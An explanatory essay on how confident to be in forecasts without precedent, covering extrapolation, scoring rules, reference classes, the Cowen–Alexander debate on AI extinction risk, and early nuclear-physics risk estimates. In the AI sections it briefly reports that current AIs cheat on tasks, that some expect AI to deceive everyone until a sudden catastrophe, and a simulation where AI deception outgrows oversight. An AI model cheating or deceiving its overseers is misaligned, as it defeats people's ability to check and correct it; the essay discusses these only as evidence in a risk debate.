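# How confident to be in forecasts about situations without precedent, and when to assume that things will stay as they are

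## What makes a forecast one without precedent

Most forecasts are based on records of similar cases. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain has data from many similar days, and an insurer who prices a policy knows how often earlier drivers crashed. A forecast without precedent concerns conditions outside the range in which anyone has gathered evidence, where past patterns may not hold. The physicists who planned the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, had to make such forecasts. Anyone who tries to predict what machines more intelligent than any human would do must make them too.

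People forecasting a situation without precedent still have to decide how confident to be. A common approach is the status quo default, which means assuming that things will stay as they are until someone proves otherwise, without evidence that this assumption fits the new conditions. This default is easy to mistake for caution. It also resembles several respectable ideas from statistics and psychology, and it takes a few concepts to tell them apart.

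### Inside and outside the observed range

Suppose an engineer has measured how far a wire stretches under loads of up to 10 kilograms. Estimating the stretch at 5.5 kilograms is interpolation, because that load is within the measured range. Estimating it at 50 kilograms is extrapolation. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) makes the same distinction and points out that interpolation works with mild assumptions, such as that the curve is smooth, while extrapolation requires further ones, because countless curves pass through the same observed points and then diverge.

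How confident to be in the forecast therefore depends a lot on where the further assumption comes from. Physicists can measure the gravitational constant in a laboratory and use it to work out the energy a rocket needs, because they know the mechanism that connects the two. Doctors who have tested a drug on adults should be much less confident about how it will affect infants, since nobody fully understands how the drug's effect changes with age.

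When the mechanism is unknown, Pfister and Bühlmann propose the general assumption that the curve behaves no more extremely outside the observed range than inside it. Suppose the wire stretches 5 millimetres at 10 kilograms, and each extra kilogram has so far added between 0.4 and 0.6 millimetres. At 50 kilograms, the stretch should then be between 21 and 29 millimetres. The range of predictions rightly widens with distance from the data. But measurements below 10 kilograms cannot test the assumption, and no such range covers a wire that snaps at 30 kilograms.

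Ordinary error bars don't account for the chance that a fitted curve fails to continue beyond the data, because statisticians usually compute them from the scatter of the observed points around the curve. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) tested 95% intervals from four methods on three real data sets, fitting each method on one part of the range and checking it on the rest. For most of the methods, the intervals contained about 95% of the points used for fitting. Beyond that range, three of the four methods covered far fewer. In one data set, which related global temperature to radiation, the relationship was curved in the fitted part and straight outside it, so the best straight line through the known points gave misleading intervals. The fourth method, which the paper proposes, kept decent coverage, but it relies on an extra assumption about how noise enters the data that suited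 these cases.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, like the roll of a die, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether the die is loaded. Error bars based on scatter mostly capture the aleatoric part. To assess the epistemic part, Shen and Meinshausen look at how much models disagree beyond the range of the data. They fitted several kinds of model to points from a cubic curve. Outside the observed range, a linear model continued in a straight line, a tree-based model went flat, and a neural network that had fitted the known points almost perfectly made arbitrary predictions.

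Tree-based models sort past cases into groups and predict from the outcomes in each group. Outside the range of those cases, their predictions form a flat line, which amounts to assuming that things will stay as they are. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a test of one such model on artificial data, in which each output was twice the first input plus three times the second plus the third, with a little noise. The training inputs ran from 0 to 1, so the outputs ran from about 0 to 6. In the hardest test, the inputs ran from 1.3 to 2.0 and the correct outputs from 7.8 to 12. The basic model cannot predict a value beyond those in its training data, so it could not predict even the lowest correct output. On inputs within the training range, it had done as well as a version built to extrapolate.

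### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that those given 20% happen about one time in five. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which are missing when the event has never happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

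Calibration is also not enough. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Scoring rules address this by penalising each forecast. The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that this rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

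Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%, and forecasts are graded by the logarithmic scoring rule, using natural logarithms. A forecaster who says 20% gets a penalty of 1.61 if the event happens and 0.22 if it does not, which averages 0.50. A forecaster who says 1% gets a penalty of 4.61 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not, which averages 0.93. Saying 50% brings a penalty of 0.69 either way, so in this example unjustified near-certainty does worse on average than a 50% forecast.

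That ranking depends on the rule. The Brier score, also proper, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the same example it averages 0.16 for the honest 20%, 0.20 for the 1% and 0.25 for the 50%, so the overconfident forecaster now beats the one who said 50%. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. Among forecasting platforms, Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. The logarithmic score seems the better fit when the worry is an event that everybody had dismissed, because its penalty has no upper limit.

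### Similar cases and mechanisms

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, each member privately estimated how long the draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, rated the team slightly below average, and the team finished the book eight years later.

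The set of similar teams is a reference class, and the 40% failure rate is a base rate, the share of past cases in which the outcome occurred. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from such figures and then adjusts for the details of the case. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the case's own plan, its parts, and the mechanism that should produce the result. The textbook team took the inside view and extrapolated from two finished chapters, which were easier than the remaining ones. Kahneman calls the base rate's accuracy in this instance a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds.

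*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) found that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. The textbook team would also have called its project new. So the claim that a situation has no reference class needs support.

But the outside view also has a weakness, because every case belongs to many classes. A person might be a smoker, a marathon runner and a resident of Naples, with a different life expectancy in each group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects most accounts of what probability is, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. The choice of class can determine the forecast when the only precedents are distant, though it may matter little when there are plenty of close ones.

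In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects that people now use the term "outside view" too loosely. He recalls someone arguing that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capability). He thinks this is backwards, since the method would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to count. He guesses that only about a fifth of appeals to the outside view involve a reference class (a set of similar past cases) at all. Many amount to a feeling that the prediction sounds weird, but gain credibility from being associated with base rates they don't use.

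### Preferring the status quo, and testing against it

Status quo bias is a tendency to choose the existing arrangement, which is different from the status quo default of expecting things to stay as they are. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read neutral descriptions of the options, while others read that one option was the existing arrangement, which tended to make that option more popular. They estimated that an option chosen by half the students under neutral wording would be chosen by about 59% when presented as the status quo.

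They found the same tendency in real decisions at Harvard University. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 were in the university's old standard plan, compared with 12% of recent enrollees of the same age. None of this involves a prediction. Whether people want things to stay as they are is separate from whether they expect them to. A dissident, for example, can detest a government and feel sure that it will last.

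The same experiments also illustrate the null hypothesis, which in statistics is a claim that a researcher sets up in order to test it, very often the claim that there is no difference. For each option, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's null hypothesis was that students choose it equally often whether or not it is the status quo. They used this hypothesis, though they did not think it likely, because it yields definite predictions that data can contradict. The data contradicted it at the 10% significance level in 31 of 54 cases, compared with the five or six expected by chance alone.

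In the other 23 cases the null hypothesis was not rejected, but that does not show that it is true. In one question, 15 of 20 students chose a bid of $120,000 when it was the status quo, and 12 of 19 chose it when it was the alternative. With so few students, chance could easily explain the gap, but the best estimate from those numbers is still a difference of 12 percentage points, not zero. Someone who assumes continued normality until it is disproved is treating it like a null hypothesis. That is a fair way to organise a test, but it is a mistake to then treat the untested claim as probable.

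### Two forecasts with the same median

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a day, and a new disease has appeared nearby. Two forecasters predict the daily number of patients next winter, and both give a median of 100. The narrow forecaster puts 90% of the probability between 95 and 105, and the wide forecaster puts 90% between 20 and 500.

The two forecasters give the same best guess, so someone who heard only that would think they agreed. But the narrow forecast is a strong claim to knowledge. It leaves a 5% chance of more than 105 patients and, if the probabilities follow a bell curve, practically no chance of 200. If nobody knows how the disease will spread, only the wide forecast reflects that. If its probabilities follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, where halving and doubling count as equal steps, it gives about a 24% chance of more than 200 patients and the same chance of fewer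 than 50. Its average is about 160, well above its median.

Now let the hospital's capacity be 200. An extra ward costs $1 million, and running out of room would cost $10 million. The ward is worth building if the chance of exceeding 200 is above 10%. The wide forecaster builds it and the narrow forecaster does not, though they share a best guess. Everything that matters for the decision sits in the tails, the unlikely values at either end. (Some people draw comfort from a spread this wide, on the ground that nobody can then show the danger to be real, but the ward is a reason to doubt that inference.)

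The logarithmic score treats the two forecasters as follows, using the density of probability at the actual number of patients:

| Actual number | Penalty, narrow forecast | Penalty, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 110 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 543 | 6.4 |

As long as nothing changes, the narrow forecaster wins every time and looks like the better judge. A single doubling then cancels the lead from about 150 such wins. That figure depends on the bell curve, which has very thin tails. A narrow forecaster who had given surprises a few percent probability would lose much less.

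However, a wide range is not good in itself. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) cites Gneiting and colleagues' 2007 principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. If the number of patients does stay between 95 and 105 in nine winters out of ten, the forecaster who gave that narrow range is right, and planning for the wider one wastes money on wards that aren't needed.

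### Why "no change" is often a good forecast

The no-change forecast, that a quantity will keep its present value, has a strong record in some fields. The best-known case is exchange rates. In 1983 the economists Meese and Rogoff compared economic models with a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay at today's level. The models did poorly at horizons of one to twelve months. Thirty years later Barbara Rossi wrote, in introducing a survey of the past decade's research, that the random walk frequently forecasts exchange rates better than economic models.

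*Exchange rate predictability* (Jackson and Magkonis, 2024) collected 8,413 forecast errors from four decades of such studies. On average, the models' errors were about 4% larger than those of the no-change forecast. Simple models did better when they assumed that exchange rates drift towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. Models also did better at longer horizons.

One reason for this record is that traders have already acted on what they expect, so today's price already reflects their expectations and only news can move it. Rossi, commenting on work by the economists Engel and West, explains that standard theory implies something close to a random walk when traders give enough weight to the future. Another reason is that a model has to estimate its coefficients from limited data and gets them somewhat wrong, while the no-change forecast has none to estimate. Many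 quantities, such as a country's population, also change slowly relative to the period being forecast.

Forecasters who ignore the no-change forecast will often do worse, but its record supports only its central guess. If a currency follows a random walk, today's value remains the best guess, while the likely range grows with the square root of time. A typical move of 3% over a month becomes about 33% over ten years. The record of no-change forecasts therefore doesn't justify a ten-year range of 95 to 105 for a currency that is at 100 today.

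The record also comes from within one regime. Jackson and Magkonis start their data in 1974 to avoid the Bretton Woods years, when governments kept exchange rates fixed. A forecaster in the 1960s who predicted no change would have had an excellent record, but that record would not have indicated what would happen when the system ended. Tournaments about AI progress have begun to supply evidence on whether no-change forecasts stay accurate through a shift of that kind.

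## Whether deep uncertainty about AI is a reason for calm

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, so we should not give much weight to predictions of human extinction. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He thought Cowen had gone from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine" without an argument, and he called this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy.

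### Cowen's argument

Cowen begins by arguing that most living Americans have known relative safety and no truly radical technological change, which is historically unusual, and that AI will end this period. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had much idea what would follow. The presses helped bring about the scientific revolution, but they also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone replaying world history would still choose to have the printing press. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such inventions, imperfectly, but that nobody is good at predicting their medium- or long-term effects.

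Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also gives a psychological reason to distrust pessimists. Because it is easier to destroy than to create, a story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, but nobody can list all the parts of a story in which society copes. He therefore expects people who argue about the future from a blank slate to grow gloomier the longer they talk, and he calls the result an illusion of predictability.

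That is a good reason to discount a vivid story, though it doesn't determine by how much. It also applies to optimistic forecasts. In the same essay, Cowen predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict that far ahead.

Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of the argument, and he tried three reconstructions.

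### Rival base rates

Perhaps Cowen meant that almost nothing ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so the base rate is very low, and that people this uncertain can't have the strong evidence needed to move away from it. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The fact that no alien ship has ever killed humanity would not be reassuring, because none has ever come.

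A forecaster who tries hard enough can still find a reference class, and Alexander finds two for AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests an extinction rate near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times in the human line, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and the older species disappeared each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Alexander offers the second class as a counter to the first, and thinks that choosing between them is as hard as answering the original question.

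Both classes have faults. If every major invention had carried a 3% chance of killing everyone, there would still be about a 5% chance of a hundred inventions passing without a disaster. The record also suffers from selection bias, because nobody would be left to count an invention that killed everyone. And most of the hundred are things like the plough, which could not conceivably have ended humanity.

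Some of the older species probably evolved into the newer ones, and none of them built its successor. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also disputed the general rule that more intelligent species dominate, arguing that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not easily wipe out the mice around them. On this view, human dominance is a single case, and it may depend on a kind of intelligence that other animals lack.

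Being unsure which class is right does not justify an estimate near zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AI belongs with the inventions, which would mean a 1% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that it belongs with the successor species, which would mean a 30% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, and most of it comes from the class the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Even if the risk for inventions were zero, the forecaster would have to give the successor class a probability of less than one in thirty to get the overall risk below 1%. That probability may be correct, but justifying it would take some knowledge of how AI works.

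### Dividing up the possibilities

The second reconstruction is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, say a hundred, and so has a 1% chance. Alexander returns to the starship example. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead. They might want to buy uranium, or be on their way to colonise Venus. By this reasoning, each harmless story added to the list lowers the estimated danger, so someone could bring the estimate close to zero just by inventing more stories.

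The reasoning depends on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which is to give outcomes equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. It works for a die, because the symmetry of the cube picks out six outcomes. With the starship nothing picks out the list, and the answer changes with the way someone draws it up:

| How to divide the outcomes | Chance that everyone dies |
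|---|---|
| The aliens kill everyone, or they don't | 50% |
| The ship is empty, or has a friendly crew, or has a deadly one | 33% |
| One deadly story and 99 harmless ones | 1% |
| The same 99 harmless stories, with the deadly one split into 33 ways of dying | 25% |

The same problem arises with measured quantities. Suppose the ship is 12 billion miles away and travels at a steady speed of between 4 and 12 billion miles a year, so that it will arrive in one to three years. Knowing nothing more, the astronomers could treat every arrival time in that range as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance that the ship arrives within two years. They could just as well treat every speed as equally likely, which gives a 75% chance, since any speed above 6 billion miles a year is fast enough.

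Cowen is right that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, but little follows from that. Any particular bridge hand is extremely unlikely, yet every player gets one. Extinction and survival each cover many specific scenarios, and the dispute is about the total probability of each.

Alexander's own rule has the same problem. He holds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number is using something besides uncertainty. This rule also applies the principle of indifference, with true and false as the two outcomes. Suppose every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, trunk-like or vesp. Giving each of the three statements 50% adds up to 150%. Alexander could reply that a person who knows about the three options is no longer totally uncertain, and should now give each a third.

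For nonsense words that is a fair reply. Nobody is so ignorant about the statement "AI will kill everyone by 2100", though. People understand its words, and they know some of what would have to happen first. They also know that "AI will kill everyone by 2100 with a virus" cannot be as likely unless a virus is the only method with any chance. So 50% is no more neutral than 1%, and both need reasons. (Some theorists would refuse to give any single number here.)

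Alexander doesn't use the 50% rule for AI himself. In 2023 he put the risk at 33%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears are misguided, cites him in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) as putting it between one in five and one in three. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to, and says it would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as normal corporate incentives encourage. He bases these figures on arguments specific to AI, about how companies train it and whether it could help to solve its own safety problems, though those arguments may be bad.

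### What an uneventful past shows

The third reconstruction is the plainest form of the status quo default: a risk counts as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander's example is the start of the covid pandemic, when some doctors found no study showing that the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence it did. There was also no evidence that it didn't, and a forecaster with no studies could have noted that several other coronaviruses already spread from person to person.

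Cowen calls extinction "a distant possibility" rather than putting its probability at zero, and Alexander complains that the phrase could mean anything from 1% to 33%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called this kind of exchange "null hypothesis football", in which each side holds to its own default assumption, safety or danger, until somebody proves it wrong.

Often "no evidence" means only that the thing hasn't happened yet. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give that. The odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

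A commenter on Astral Codex Ten brought up Russian roulette, where surviving once does not show that it was safe to play. We can use the rule to quantify this. Suppose a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet. Someone spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and hears a click. A click has a probability of 5/6 if the gun is loaded and 1 if it is empty, so the chance that it is loaded falls from 50% to 45%. After ten clicks, with a fresh spin each time, it is 14%. Suppose instead that a box may contain a bomb set to go off at noon. Ten quiet minutes at nine in the morning are equally likely with or without the bomb, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the silence is no evidence that the box is safe.

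AI might resemble either. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI is dangerous at every level of ability, with a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, a 10% chance that it is dangerous only once it is far more capable than people, and an 80% chance that it is safe. Ten uneventful years follow, in which AI stays below that level. The probability of the first kind of danger falls from 10% to about 4%, because if AI were dangerous in that way, there would have been only a 35% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. The probability of the second kind rises slightly, to nearly 11%. The total probability that AI is dangerous therefore falls from 20% to 14%. The ten years are some evidence of safety, but most of the remaining probability of danger is for the second kind, which can't be tested while AI stays below that level.

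According to an argument that has circulated on Astral Codex Ten, safety advocates feared AI systems trained with 10^23 computing operations, then feared the next size up, and were wrong each time. If those advocates gave a large probability to disaster at those sizes, they should now lower their estimates. If they were talking about machines well beyond human ability, the safety of these systems is much weaker evidence against their forecasts.

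It is more useful to look for smaller events that the two sides would expect at different rates, since these can change an estimate long before anyone knows the final outcome. Alexander gives examples in *My AI Opinions*. Many current AIs already cheat on their tasks, which he counts as evidence for danger, while language models seem surprisingly friendly and don't appear to plot, which he counts as evidence for safety.

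Cowen makes a related argument against people who expect no warning at all. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, he describes a debate in which several of them insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise, because AI would deceive everyone until then. He concluded that the next twenty years of evidence would persuade nobody new, and asked why anyone should hold the view now. It is logically consistent to hold it, since a person who thinks there is a 20% chance of a bomb in the box, and expects silence until noon either way, should stay at 20% all morning. But Cowen is right that events can never support such a view. It has to rest entirely on the original case for the bomb, and a silent morning gives people who weren't convinced by that case no reason to change their minds.

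### Reversing the question

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias in people's preferences. Suppose someone believes that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

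A similar test might work on forecasts. When someone predicts that AI will stop improving, one can ask why the ceiling should be at today's level, and whether the same reasoning would have put it at the level of three years ago. Alexander (2026) does roughly this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which goes through doubts about further progress that Pinker voiced in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, for example, the issue was whether larger models would get past GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two, and GPT-4 did. Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but he knows of no compelling argument for any particular point, including "right here". Reasoning that puts the ceiling at the present whenever someone uses it is very little help in working out where the ceiling is.

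However, the adaptation fails as a general test of forecasts. Someone who thinks that every change would be for the worse is claiming that the present is at an optimum, which would be a coincidence. But people can forecast no change without thinking the present is special. A trader can be confident that the euro will neither rise nor fall by 20% next month because exchange rates seldom move that fast.

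The opposite change may also be unlikely for reasons unrelated to bias. AI will probably not become less capable, if only because companies keep copies of the models they have. So a forecaster's rejection of both directions is not, by itself, evidence of bias. The request for a cause is the part of the test worth keeping, and it should apply to trend forecasters too, because they assume that the present rate of improvement will last.

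### The best case for Cowen

Cowen's essay works better as advice about a decision than as a forecast. He considers the objection that no one would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the calm decades are ending anyway, with American dominance under strain, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI and may as well gain its benefits. These could include help with other threats to humanity's survival. He also thinks China may develop AI first if Americans wait, since he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

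Cowen has kept this view. In 2026 a friend asked him what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, and he answered "Not much." The Free Press summarised an article he wrote that March as a warning that America's enemies will not slow AI down, however tempting it is for the government to do so.

If waiting is as risky as going ahead with AI, uncertainty is no reason to wait, and calling this argument a fallacy doesn't refute it. But the argument depends on comparing the two risks, and someone who is radically agnostic about AI can't make that comparison. Even if development has to go ahead, people can still ask for safety checks. Cowen would probably agree with this last point, since he supports AI safety work and has funded some of it.

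He mocks nine-part arguments for doom, and arithmetic supports his suspicion of long arguments. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being right. At 80% a step, it has a 13% chance. A reader who found every step persuasive may easily come away more confident than that. But this calculation only applies when the conclusion needs all nine steps. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 18%.

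Someone who had believed every past prediction of catastrophe would have been wrong many times. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* points out that people can argue that many technologies, from genetic engineering to video games, will lead to unforeseen catastrophe.

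That record justifies starting from a lower estimate but not ignoring the details of a new case, as an example in *Rock is Strong* shows.

A security guard hears a noise every night. It has always been the wind, so he eventually stops checking. If burglars come once in fifteen years, he will be right on 99.98% of nights to assume it is the wind. But he is no more useful than a guard who is asleep, because he will miss the burglars when they come.

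Cowen had replied to Alexander by 30 March 2023, when Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) linked to the reply. Alexander then responded, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, they disagreed partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's essay.

That spring Cowen also changed his demand, and asked for a mathematical model of the risk from AI. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him saying on the podcast EconTalk that covid and climate change have models that people can inspect and test against data, while twenty years of worry about AI had not produced one. One respondent pointed to a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Another built a simple simulation in which AI became better aligned with human aims until its skill at deception outgrew human oversight.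 Its maker reports that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

Asking for a model is reasonable, because a model would expose the assumptions, but it is an odd request from a radical agnostic. If nobody can foresee these futures, a model of them would only be a more elaborate illusion of predictability, and one respondent to the challenge said almost exactly that. Cowen has also become willing to forecast. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of a talk in which he expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks.

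More recently Cowen has asked people worried about AI to invest according to their beliefs. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out when prices fall, and suspects that people who don't bother are less worried than they say. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone, which would make the payout pointless. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios include a period of visible alarm, when the options could be sold at a profit. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Yglesias adds that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some of it paid off well.

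The test does work on people who expect a slow, visible collapse and have done nothing about it. It doesn't work on Chivers, because he and an optimist may have the same median forecast for the stock market and disagree only about how likely an outcome is in which no contract is worth anything.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) treats uncertainty as a reason to examine the risk rather than a reason for calm. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he could not tell how worried he should be and wanted more people to think about the question. He estimates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

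Research requires little sacrifice by that standard, but slowing AI down might require more. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 12 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would do more good than harm if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, but not if it lowered it by only 0.1. Counting future generations as well would make the case for delay much stronger.

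## Nuclear chain reactions, the ignition of the atmosphere and the Large Hadron Collider

Cowen and Alexander disagree about a technology that nobody can model well. Physicists have made similar judgements with much better theories. Several times since 1939 they have asked whether an experiment could set off a destructive process that nobody had seen, and we can now check some of their reasoning against what happened.

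### The French experiment

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei. After this was discovered, people wondered whether a laboratory sample might blow up a whole city. Jean Harrington's *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (1940) reassured readers of *Scientific American*. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, and it had died out. The team cautioned that this might be true only of its own experiment. Harrington reported this caution but added that most scientists thought the result very likely held in general.

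Whether a chain reaction dies out depends on its multiplication factor, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After fifty generations, there are about 5 if the factor is 0.9 and about 117,000 if it is 1.1. The French team's factor was below 1, so its reaction stopped. But a modest change in the conditions can raise the factor above 1, and the reaction then grows instead of dying out.

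Physicists soon found two ways to do that. The first was to slow down the neutrons, which leave a split nucleus at high speed. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare variety of uranium in which most of the fission occurs. A material used to slow neutrons is called a moderator. Ordinary water works as a moderator but absorbs too many neutrons, while heavy water and very pure graphite absorb far fewer. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used graphite to achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. The second way, which bomb designers used, was to change the fuel to nearly pure uranium-235 or to plutonium, in which fast neutrons can keep the reaction going without a moderator.

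Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who first explained fission, wrote in a scientific review that uranium was unlikely to produce anything much more dangerous than ordinary explosives. He looked at the question again in February 1940. By the time Harrington's article appeared that May, he and Rudolf Peierls had secretly told the British government that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might make a bomb.

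Harrington was right that the samples at Columbia University could not have blown up New York. The mistake was to extend the result to chain reactions in general. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, discusses the article in a blog post with the same title, *Don't Worry*. He suggests checking whether people can change the conditions, whether the result extends smoothly to new conditions, and whether the danger depends on what seems impossible. The French result failed the first two checks. To illustrate the third, Sandberg grants that AI systems may always make some things up, but points out that people can be dangerous even though they do the same.

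Sandberg's check on changing conditions is easy to forget because a moderated pile of uranium is unlikely to arise by accident. But physicists were looking for an arrangement that would work. An experiment's failure under natural conditions is weak evidence about what will happen once skilled people try to make it succeed.

Even physicists who thought a chain reaction unlikely disagreed about what to do. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of nuclear chain reactions in 1933, wanted to keep fission research secret, and Fermi responded "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it.

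### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised a worse possibility at a meeting in Berkeley. An atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and the energy from that fusion might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who would head the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. However, *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not use experimental data to rule it out.

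The best-known calculation is in a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses, so they compared the gain with the loss at every temperature. Where they were uncertain, they chose to overestimate the danger.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first calculated the gain. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei react more easily than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. They assumed that every fusion released this much, though many would release less. They also assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. For gentler collisions they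 calculated the gain twice, once assuming that fusion was just as likely and once using a formula in which it rapidly becomes less likely at lower energies.

They then calculated the energy loss. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Hotter electrons radiate faster, so their temperature settles where they lose energy as fast as they receive it.

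The safety factor is the loss divided by the gain, and a fire could spread only if this factor fell below 1. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

The volume of hot air matters too. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so in a smaller fireball much of its energy would escape. Heating a ball of air with that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of it would go there. About one kilogram of plutonium underwent fission in the first bomb.

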